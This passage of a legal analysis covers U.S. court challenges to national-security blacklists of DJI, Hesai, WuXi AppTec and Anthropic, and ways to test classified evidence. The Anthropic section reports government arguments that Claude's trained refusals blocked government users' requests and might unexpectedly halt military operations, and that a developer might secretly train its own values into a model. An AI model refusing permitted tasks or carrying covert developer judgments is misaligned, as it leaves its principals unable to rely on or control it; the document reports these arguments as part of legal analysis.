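DJI argued only the second. One of its largest American contractors and another major client had stopped buying from it, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. Garcia compared this with an earlier case about a dairy company that depended almost entirely on government contracts. An official finding that the company "lacked integrity" had effectively put it out of business. DJI had lost customers but was nowhere near losing its trade. By its own account, it was still the market leader years after its first listing,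 and Garcia cited congressional testimony that it held 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

Four days later, on August 18, Hesai won on the first way of meeting the test. Its sensors use laser light to build a three-dimensional picture of a vehicle's surroundings, mostly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars. The government did not dispute the damage to Hesai's reputation. It argued that Hesai had not named any contract, grant or loan that it wanted but could not get. Garcia answered that a company suffers the legal harm when the government disqualifies it from competing. When the Supreme Court considered the notice that barred liquor shops from serving an alleged drinker, it had not asked whether she planned to buy liquor.

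DJI faced the same kind of exclusion and mentioned in its brief that it could not contract with the Pentagon. But DJI did not argue that this exclusion was the "plus", and appeals courts generally refuse to decide a point that a party has only mentioned in passing. Garcia, who wrote both opinions, explained in a footnote to the second that DJI had relied exclusively on the other theory.

So the two rulings are consistent, and DJI's defeat does not mean that a listed company has no constitutional protection. DJI could presumably make the missing argument in a challenge to its 2026 listing. Hesai had not disavowed an interest in federal contracts and grants, which were not too remote from its business. Garcia did not decide whether a company with no realistic interest in them would also have a claim, so the government could still argue that it would not.

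### What Hesai saw, and when

Hesai learned it was on the list when the Pentagon published it on January 31, 2024. In March the company sent a long letter and a sworn statement from its chief executive, who said Hesai had never designed its sensors to military specifications. Hesai sued in May.

Eleven days before the September hearing, the Pentagon asked for a postponement because it had new information. On October 15 it removed Hesai from the list and immediately relisted it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the first decision had relied on one ground, an affiliation with the industry ministry. The new decision relied on four grounds and a separate finding that Hesai contributed to the defense industry. Hesai saw none of the new material before the decision was final.

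Government lawyers admitted that an article from Defense One, a military news site, had been critical to the finding of a contribution. But the Pentagon left the article out of the file, because of what it called an administrative error, and did not add it until three weeks after Hesai had filed its main brief. The trial judge found this "perplexing" but considered the article anyway, because it supported the Pentagon's earlier point that this kind of sensor has military uses.

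The trial judge upheld the listing in July 2025. The judge thought any due process violation had been harmless, because Hesai had already sent its letters and had not identified any further evidence or argument it would have offered.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision on due process alone. Garcia held that, under the rule from the terrorist-designation cases, the Secretary should have let Hesai answer the unclassified evidence first. Garcia did not decide whether Hesai belongs on the list.

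### When officials can act without warning

The government argued that it could skip this step because advance notice might help companies "obscure their ties to foreign governments". For example, companies could move assets into new entities or conceal their owners. The worry is reasonable, since ownership is one of the grounds for a listing and a company can change its owners on paper.

But the government needed a "particularized" showing, meaning it had to explain why warning this company would cause harm. Garcia looked at two cases in which courts had let officials act first. In 1974 the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because its owner could otherwise have moved, destroyed or hidden it. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit accepted the closure of a Palestinian office without a prior hearing because international relations were volatile.

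Hesai's situation was very different because its shares trade publicly and it had already been on the list for months when the Pentagon decided to list it again. The government could not say why a second notice would have given Hesai more reason to hide anything.

The Pentagon could still invoke the exception, and would have a better case against a privately held company that did not know it was under review, particularly if officials had seen it preparing to move assets. But if officials learned this from intelligence, they might need classified evidence to prove that they had to act quickly. A judge would then use evidence withheld from the company to decide whether it should have had a chance to reply.

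### Why the error was not harmless

The government's argument that the mistake had changed nothing is somewhat persuasive, because Hesai had seen the unclassified reasons by the time of the appeal and still had not said what it would have added.

Garcia rejected it because the Secretary had skipped the required procedure entirely. In that situation, a court can't treat the error as harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. Hesai's earlier letters did not remove the uncertainty, because Hesai wrote them in response to a decision based on one ground, and the Secretary's new decision had several more.

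A practical reason to prefer this approach is that the Secretary can change his mind when he reads a good reply, even if some evidence still points the other way. A judge who reads the same reply later asks only whether the Secretary had enough evidence, and the threshold is low. If companies had to prove that their reply would have changed the outcome, officials would have little reason to ask for it before the decision.

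As in the terrorism cases, the judges left Hesai's 2024 designation in place and sent the matter back so that the Secretary could give the company the procedure he owed it. Hesai is also on the June 2026 list, and Garcia remarked that the Pentagon may already have repeated the failure in that listing. The ruling may force the Pentagon to revise its listing procedure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Section 1260H Listings, Affiliate Past Performance, and Best-Value Awards*. The reconsideration process in the June notice would not satisfy the ruling, because it begins only after a company is listed.

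Hesai's right covers only unclassified material. DJI had a redacted finding but had not shown a protected interest, while Hesai had a protected interest but its appeal did not depend on redacted reasons. A company with both a redacted finding and a protected interest would raise the question about critical reliance on secret evidence that the D.C. Circuit left open in 2010.

### WuXi and the 5.32% mistake

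WuXi AppTec's case shows what a company can do when it can read the Pentagon's reasons. WuXi has more than 1,000 American customers, who brought in about 70% of its revenue in 2025.

WuXi had talked to the Pentagon for almost two years. It briefed officials in August 2024, answered their follow-up questions and did not appear on the January 2025 list. In August 2025 it asked for another meeting, which took place that November. WuXi did not know that the Deputy Secretary had told Congress in October that it belonged on the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon released a list that included WuXi and withdrew it about an hour later. On June 8 WuXi wrote to dispute the three published grounds, and within hours the Pentagon listed it on the same grounds.

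None of these contacts gave WuXi the evidence. When it finally read the internal report, it found that the Pentagon had misunderstood its sources. WuXi shares made up 5.32% of an investment fund's portfolio, but the Pentagon had concluded that a Chinese state-owned aviation group held 5.32% of WuXi through that fund. WuXi calculated that the fund had held about $200,000 of WuXi shares, or roughly 0.001% of the company. A 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

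The other two grounds came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon wrote that WuXi had received approval to run studies with universities under a defense agency and with a military hospital. But the table listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as a "Third-Party Laboratory". The applicants were mostly large drug companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which was the applicant for the study at the military hospital. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would also make the University of Michigan, the applicant for another study in the table, a Chinese military company.

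On August 7 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation while the case continued. Boasberg accepted that he owed the Pentagon great deference on national security. That deference covers debatable inferences, such as the one about DJI's tax breaks, but the Pentagon had misread its sources on WuXi.

WuXi's customers began to cancel or move their work within weeks of the listing. WuXi was unlikely to get much of it back, because a drug maker that has qualified a new supplier has little reason to repeat the process. WuXi also could not recover the lost money from the government, which is immune from most claims for damages.

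If the Pentagon had shown WuXi the report before listing it, WuXi could have corrected the ownership mistake with a single letter. This is good evidence for the rule that Garcia applied to Hesai eleven days later, and a reason to worry about DJI's redacted section. If the Pentagon had classified its reasoning about WuXi's ownership, WuXi could not have pointed out the error. A judge reading alone might have caught it by checking the cited web post, but the page numbers in WuXi's file run past 4,800, and nobody with a motive to look would have been there to help.

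The case might also have moved more slowly if the Pentagon had relied on classified evidence. Boasberg noted that it had identified no classified intelligence about WuXi. He contrasted this with a 2021 sanctions case in which the same court refused an injunction, partly because there might have been a dense classified record behind the sanctions. A company in that position may have to wait for a final judgment and lose customers in the meantime.

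The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list on November 9, 2026, citing the injunction in its notice, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). In the notice, it kept the option of listing WuXi again "on additional or supplementary grounds", according to Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

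WuXi also faces a separate law, the BIOSECURE Act, which will restrict federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients from using certain biotechnology companies. The White House budget office is due to publish the first list of those companies by December 18, 2026. A company can qualify by being on the Pentagon's list. But Ropes & Gray pointed out that the office could still name WuXi without relying on that list if it finds that WuXi is under a foreign adversary's direction or control and poses a risk to national security.

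## Anthropic: a security designation of an American AI developer

Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, challenged two Pentagon designations in 2026. It could read the case against it, as could WuXi AppTec, which could then correct the Pentagon's mistake about its ownership. In California the government's whole explanation was a four-page memorandum, which the judge quoted in a public judgment. The dispute therefore shows how courts treat a claim of national-security risk when the government argues it openly. Even so, a trial court and an appeals court reached opposite results on many of the same facts within a month.

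### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose a target and fire on it by itself.

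In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon officials thought that the military should decide how to use its own tools within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto.

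On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the Pentagon now uses the name Department of War) gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X, barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, and called the decision final.

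The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memorandum on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the determination itself until March 19.

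The Pentagon had never before used the supply-chain label against an American company, Quartz (2026) reported.

### The two laws

Hegseth used two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Each lets him keep a supplier out of certain technology contracts and stop contractors from using that supplier in work for the Pentagon. Under both, he must find in writing that doing so is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But Congress defined the risk differently in each law and gave suppliers different procedural rights.

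| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company before the decision | the law does not require it | the law requires it, except in an urgent case |
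| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | the Pentagon won on September 25 |

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials and explain his decision to congressional committees, but it does not require him to warn the supplier. The California judge, Rita Lin, presumed that Congress left out a warning requirement because it expected most hostile suppliers to be foreign and to have no due process rights. Section 4713 requires the Secretary to notify the supplier and give it a chance to respond before he decides. He may "temporarily delay" this step if an urgent national-security interest requires him to act at once, but must then complete it as soon as practicable.

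Both laws also provide for secret evidence. Section 3252 lets the Secretary withhold some or all of his reasons if he finds that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them, and Congress barred courts from reviewing action he takes under that power. Under section 4713, the notice must include the information behind the decision, but only as far as national security and law enforcement allow. If the supplier sues, the government gives the classified part of the record to the judges in private, without showing it to the supplier.

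Pentagon regulations for section 3252 require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, whose staff would be the natural source of any classified evidence. The officials who recommended Anthropic's designation instead cited an analysis from the Pentagon's chief information officer and attached Michael's memorandum.

### The memorandum and the California judgment

Michael wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He concluded that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

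Anthropic replied with sworn evidence about how it delivers Claude. Once it hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access the model, change it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations.

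The government offered nothing to contradict this. According to Lin, it backed away from the claim about access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. So the main technical argument for designating the company under section 3252 failed once the company could answer it.

Michael could have learned this before March 3 by sending Anthropic his memorandum. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to some kind of hearing before the government acted, that there had been a serious risk of error, and that officials had shown no urgency that would justify skipping the hearing. She also held that the Pentagon's procedural errors, which it conceded, were not harmless.

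Still, an earlier exchange might have changed the Pentagon's reasons but not its decision. Hegseth received Anthropic's objections to the section 4713 designation in the spring and refused on June 3 to reconsider. By then the government also had an argument about trust. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously" train its own moral and policy judgments into a future version of Claude.

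This argument is stronger than the one about remote access, because Anthropic does control the training. Lin found no evidence for it in Anthropic's case. Nobody had explained why the Pentagon's tests of each new version would miss such a change, and Anthropic had openly told officials what it objected to. But no set of tests can cover every order a model might receive in a war, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry about what its tests would miss. It is harder to explain why it should worry about Anthropic more than other developers.

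Michael gave two reasons specific to the company. He wrote that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin pointed out that this was an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. A commander might still find it a serious constraint to have to phone a vendor during an operation.

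Michael's other reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Lin observed that the record did not show whether the executive doubted the software's ability to do the job or the legality or morality of the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Lin also thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and Michael was still trying to make a deal with it the day after the designation. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The government could want Anthropic's help in finding software flaws without wanting to depend on it in combat. That would be a reason to choose another supplier for combat systems, but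 it does not explain banning Anthropic's services in every federal agency.

The actions Lin reviewed went far beyond military procurement. They were the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Section 3252 does not authorize the Secretary to make other agencies drop a supplier or to stop every defense contractor from doing business with it. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department had described the designation much more narrowly. The department's lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national-security system.

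Many contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude before this clarification, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. Lin suspended the measures in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, while confirming that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

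### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers.

Katsas began with section 4713's definition of the risk, which is met if "any person" might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and so keep it from working. He read this as requiring no bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", he wrote, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If a supplier designs a product to refuse some tasks its military customer may order, the customer faces the same failure whatever the supplier's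 motive.

Katsas then described how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and trains it on a "constitution", a set of written principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. He noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Michael had written that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

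The majority's reasoning did not depend on Anthropic being able to interfere with a deployed model. When Anthropic said that it had no "kill switch", Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". A military that kept an old model to avoid new restrictions would soon fall behind. This answer avoids the factual mistake that had damaged the government's case in California.

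Lin found that the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the model. The refusals the government cited most often in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic resolved that problem with the agency and other companies, and the Pentagon had a separate version. Still, a model that has learned to value privacy might refuse a surveillance task without anyone at Anthropic intending it, so some risk remains even though the restrictions are only contractual.

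Katsas gave the Secretary wide latitude in weighing that risk. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The D.C. Circuit had accepted similar predictions about Kaspersky and China Telecom, but those cases involved fears of foreign control, whereas the worry about Anthropic was that it might act on its own declared principles.

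The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argued that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage anything. It also argued that officials who answer to the President and the public should make decisions about war.

The statute requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures. In California, Lin had found nothing in the record showing what alternatives the Pentagon had considered. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" because examining every use of Claude by every major contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a sensible reason for not studying each use separately, but a less persuasive one for not considering simpler options, such as keeping Claude out of weapons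 and operational planning while allowing it for office work.

### Urgency and the missing notice

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had no real emergency and so had to give it notice before excluding it. The majority held that any breach of the statute was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth. The Pentagon had sent the company its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth rejected the company's reply in June. On the constitutional claim, Katsas held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company first and hear from it afterward.

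Five weeks earlier, the same court had ruled for Hesai because the Pentagon had not shown a particular need to skip prior notice. Two differences help the government here. Section 4713 expressly permits delayed notice in urgent cases, and Anthropic, unlike Hesai, had responded to the reasons at issue and received a new decision before the court ruled.

The claim of urgency is harder to accept. The Pentagon had been negotiating over these restrictions for months, and it gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth also wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. His officials could have sent Michael's concerns to Amodei with the ultimatum of February 24. The government's best answer is that replacing software safely takes time, and that each new use of Claude in the meantime would have deepened the military's dependence on it. Judges are reluctant to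 second-guess that kind of timing during a war.

The majority's approach to harmless error also gives officials less reason to consult a company before acting against it. A company that replies after the decision has to persuade the person who made it, and Hegseth had told the public that his decision was final. If his later refusal to reconsider proves that earlier notice would have made no difference, then officials can excuse almost any failure to give notice by refusing to change their minds.

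### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, thought section 4713 did not authorize the designation. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and reasoned that it covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. In her view, Congress had not meant to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes, as Bot Mutiny quoted her. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse misreports her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.

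The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. But it ended the list with "otherwise manipulate", which suggests that sabotage and malicious tampering are examples of the manipulation it had in mind. The change from "adversary" in the 2010 law to "any person" in the 2018 law supports the majority's view of who can pose a risk, but does not settle what that person has to do to pose one.

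In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law. He argued that Congress's statements about it describe a different kind of threat.

Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. The majority's reading does seem to cover any AI developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks, which every major developer does to some degree. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that milder measures were not available. But these requirements may not restrain him much, because the majority accepted a complete break with Anthropic without examining the alternatives in detail.

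In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the trade association CCIA called the result troubling for contractors. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, had supported Anthropic in the case.

Henderson has not generally been hostile to the government on national security. In 2010 she was the judge who thought classified evidence alone could support a terrorist designation. She disagreed here about what a statute means, and could do so without questioning the Pentagon's assessment of the danger.

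### Retaliation or a failed negotiation

Anthropic also claimed that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public views on AI safety and had used security as a pretext. Lin agreed. Henderson did not rule on the claim because she had already found the action unlawful. Katsas and Rao rejected it.

Lin first considered what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael complained in the memorandum that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Officials had also announced the punishment on social media before they began the formal process, which she thought made sense only as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic. She added that the company's restrictions had been in place for two years and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk.

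Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found no link between that advocacy and the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a contract worth up to $200 million. The talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas disregarded most of the insults in Hegseth's post and stressed its repeated demand for access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

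The timing can't settle this, because Anthropic refused the term and published its refusal on the same day. The February 24 meeting gives Katsas's view some support, since Hegseth threatened the designation there two days before Amodei's statement. But the press had been covering the dispute since January, and Amodei had discussed AI safety in a New York Times interview on February 12. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until after the disagreement became public.

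Michael's memorandum does not fully support either court's account. He listed four things that had raised the risk: the contract terms Anthropic insisted on, the approval role, its hostility in the press, and its questions about the military operation. Three of these concern how the Pentagon could use Claude, so Lin may have gone too far in calling the press criticism the principal reason. But Michael also counted public criticism as part of the security risk, which is hard to reconcile with Katsas's finding that speech had no causal role.

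If the officials had mixed motives, much depends on which side has to prove what. Under the Ninth Circuit test that Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech. Lin held that the government had not proved this. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

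The government argued in California that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. It added that officials had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, which they would have been unlikely to do if they wanted revenge. Lin instead took the negotiations as a sign that officials were willing to do business with Anthropic quietly once they had punished it in public.

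### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts do not contradict each other on the meaning of the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, whose definition is narrower. A supplier that openly limits how customers use its product could fall outside a law about adversaries who "subvert" systems but inside a law about anyone who "manipulates" them. The D.C. Circuit did not review, and so did not approve, Trump's order to all agencies or the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

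The courts do disagree about whether the government acted because of Anthropic's speech and whether it had time to hear from the company before acting. The statutory definitions can't explain those differences. Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, after the same negotiations, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the reasons for each. The rules on burden of proof explain part of the disagreement about speech, and section 4713's exception for urgent cases explains part of the disagreement about notice. The rest comes from how much each court trusted the Pentagon's account of its reasons.

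Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, where the government had challenged her March order. Both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Section 4713 alone is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them, so the Pentagon's victory has more practical effect on military work than Lin's judgment does. Lin's judgment matters more for the rest of Anthropic's business because it removed the wider bans.

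On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that he had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and earlier rulings of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

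The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take it, because that court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation stays in force unless the full court reverses here or the Supreme Court intervenes.

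## Ways to test evidence a company cannot see

Anthropic had read the Pentagon's memorandum, so it could show that the Pentagon was wrong about Anthropic's access to deployed models. If officials had classified the memorandum, somebody else would have had to find the mistake. A judge, a lawyer with a security clearance, a technical expert or a government watchdog could try, but each would know less about the company's products than its own engineers do.

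| Method | Who sees the evidence | Who can contradict it | What the company learns | What security risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only review | The judge | Nobody on the company's side | Often only the result | Very low |
| Unclassified summary | The judge sees the original, the company only the summary | The company, on the points in the summary | The subject of the concern, and sometimes the main allegation | Low, though a detail may point to a source |
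| Cleared counsel | The judge and the company's own lawyer | The lawyer, without telling the client what is in the file | Little beyond any summary | A leak or a slip by the lawyer |
| Special advocate | The judge and a cleared lawyer who does not work for the company | The advocate, usually without asking the company | In some cases, the gist of the allegation | Low |
| Independent technical expert | The expert and whoever appointed the expert | The expert, on technical points | Whatever the expert may publish | A leak of government or company secrets |
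| Inspector general or congressional committee | Investigators, or members and their cleared staff | Investigators or members, often after the decision | Whatever they publish | Low for a few investigators, higher for a large committee |

### What a judge can find alone

American courts mostly rely on a judge who reads the classified file in private, which sometimes exposes a weak case. In the Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), Judge Susan Graber described a case in which the government had used classified evidence to try to exclude foreigners who had lived in the United States for years. The trial judge read the file and found nothing about the residents themselves except their nominal membership of a foreign organization that had engaged in terrorism. The government lost. On appeal in 1995, the Ninth Circuit said it would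 be hard to design a procedure "more likely to result in erroneous deprivations".

That trial judge could see what was missing from the file. A plausible false statement is much harder to catch. A trial judge may now read the redacted finding about DJI, and will probably notice if it names no military customer. But DJI may be the only one who would know if a customer named in the finding had actually bought its drones from another company.

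### Al Haramain: summaries and cleared lawyers

Graber's own case concerned the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, a charity that ran a prayer house and distributed religious publications. In February 2004 the Treasury Department froze its assets while investigating whether it supported terrorism, and gave no reasons. The Treasury specifically asked for only one item, a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed to prisoners and others. The charity therefore defended its Korans, which turned out to be irrelevant. It also guessed correctly that it needed to defend a donation of more than $150,000 that it had sent to its Saudi namesake for relief work in Chechnya.

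The Treasury designated the charity that September and mentioned the Chechen money in a press release. It did not say until 2008 that it also objected to two of the charity's leaders. One of them, Soliman Al-Buthe, said he would have resigned from the board if he had known he was the problem, though he did not resign after 2008 either. The Treasury redacted much of the memorandum behind its 2008 decision. It gave the charity no summary of the classified evidence and did not let a cleared lawyer read it.

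The charity argued that the Treasury could not use secret evidence at all. Graber rejected this, because officials would then have to reveal the evidence or leave a supporter of terrorism alone. She accepted a narrower argument that the Treasury had to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness. The Treasury could give the charity an unclassified summary, so that it would at least know what subject to address. Or the charity's lawyer could get a security clearance and read the file under a court order not to disclose it. Either step could help the charity correct simple errors, and Graber thought the Treasury would benefit from the corrections too.

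The Treasury said these steps would be too much work, given how many people it designates, but did not claim that they would endanger security. The judges were not persuaded, since most of those people are probably foreign, many have no constitutional rights, and very few seem to reply. In a similar case about the charity KindHearts, the Treasury had summarized its classified evidence in three pages. The Ohio judge in that case told the government to declassify or summarize its evidence and, if that was impossible or not enough, to let the charity's lawyer read it.

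Graber acknowledged that both steps have limits. Sometimes the subject is secret, so officials can't write a useful summary. They may also have good reason to keep a file even from a lawyer with a clearance. The Supreme Court had recently described a case in which disclosure to a few lawyers led to a leak of military secrets.

In a case against a technology company, the lawyer's inability to discuss the evidence may be a bigger problem than the risk of a leak. A lawyer who reads that a company can reprogram its drones remotely would need to ask an engineer whether that is true, and the question could reveal the secret. Anthropic is better placed than most companies because the Pentagon had already cleared it to handle top-secret material. If any of its engineers have clearances, officials could let one of them read the file with the lawyer. That would be much harder to arrange for a Chinese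 company such as DJI.

Al Haramain's victory on procedure did not change the outcome. Judge Graber required the charity to prove that it would plausibly have changed the result if the procedure had been fair. The charity had known about the allegation over the Chechen donation and had failed to satisfy the Treasury. It also could not change its history with the Saudi organization. The judges had read the classified file and were confident that better access to it would have made no difference.

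That reasoning is partly circular. The judges had called the unclassified evidence "not overwhelming", so the classified evidence probably added to their confidence. The charity had to show what it would have said about papers it had never read, and the judges used those papers to conclude that its answer would not have mattered. The D.C. Circuit demanded more of the government in Hesai's case, where any uncertainty about the effect of the missing procedure was enough for the company to win.

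Challenges to CFIUS actions and section 4713 designations go to the D.C. Circuit, which does not have to follow *Al Haramain*, a Ninth Circuit decision.

### Special advocates in Britain

British courts use a lawyer who argues for the company but can't freely talk to it. This arrangement already existed in some immigration cases, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to ordinary civil cases. Before then, the government could protect secret evidence in those cases only by excluding it, so that neither side could use it. Ministers complained that they had to settle claims they might have been able to defend. Sir Duncan Ouseley, who reviewed the Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), recalled that this was called a "world of second-best solutions" in the parliamentary debates.

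The procedure has several steps:

1. The government, or sometimes another party, asks the court to declare that secret material may come up in the case.
2. One or more special advocates, who hold security clearances, read the material. They can argue that the company should see more of it.
3. The court decides what the government may withhold from the company and its lawyers.
4. The judge hears the government and the special advocates in a closed session, without the company or its lawyers.
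5. The judge publishes an open judgment and may also write a closed one.

A special advocate can look for and press the company's objections, which a judge reading the secret file alone would have to imagine. The company can brief the advocate before the advocate reads the file, but it does not yet know which facts will matter. After that, the advocate generally can't consult the company without the court's permission. Ouseley recommended dropping this requirement when the government agrees to the message. This would save time, but the advocate would still have to show the government the question.

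Special advocates were among those who sent Ouseley evidence. He set aside objections to the principle of closed hearings and dealt with practical complaints. He accepted the advocates' proposal to change the rules on written arguments in closed cases, and said officials should decide "urgently" what support the advocates needed and make sure they got it. He also called for a secure database of summaries of closed judgments, open to both the advocates and the government's lawyers, which would help advocates find earlier secret rulings they could rely on.

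Ouseley wanted each annual report on the procedure to show which problems with the advocates' support remained. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) says there were enough cleared court staff, but does not list the advocates' problems.

### Two forced sales under the 2021 Act

The British government has sought closed proceedings in three challenges under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo takeovers, much as CFIUS and the President can. The Ministry of Justice lists them as Nexperia, LetterOne and FTDI. Nexperia's case was still open in June 2025, and the court had not ruled on the government's request.

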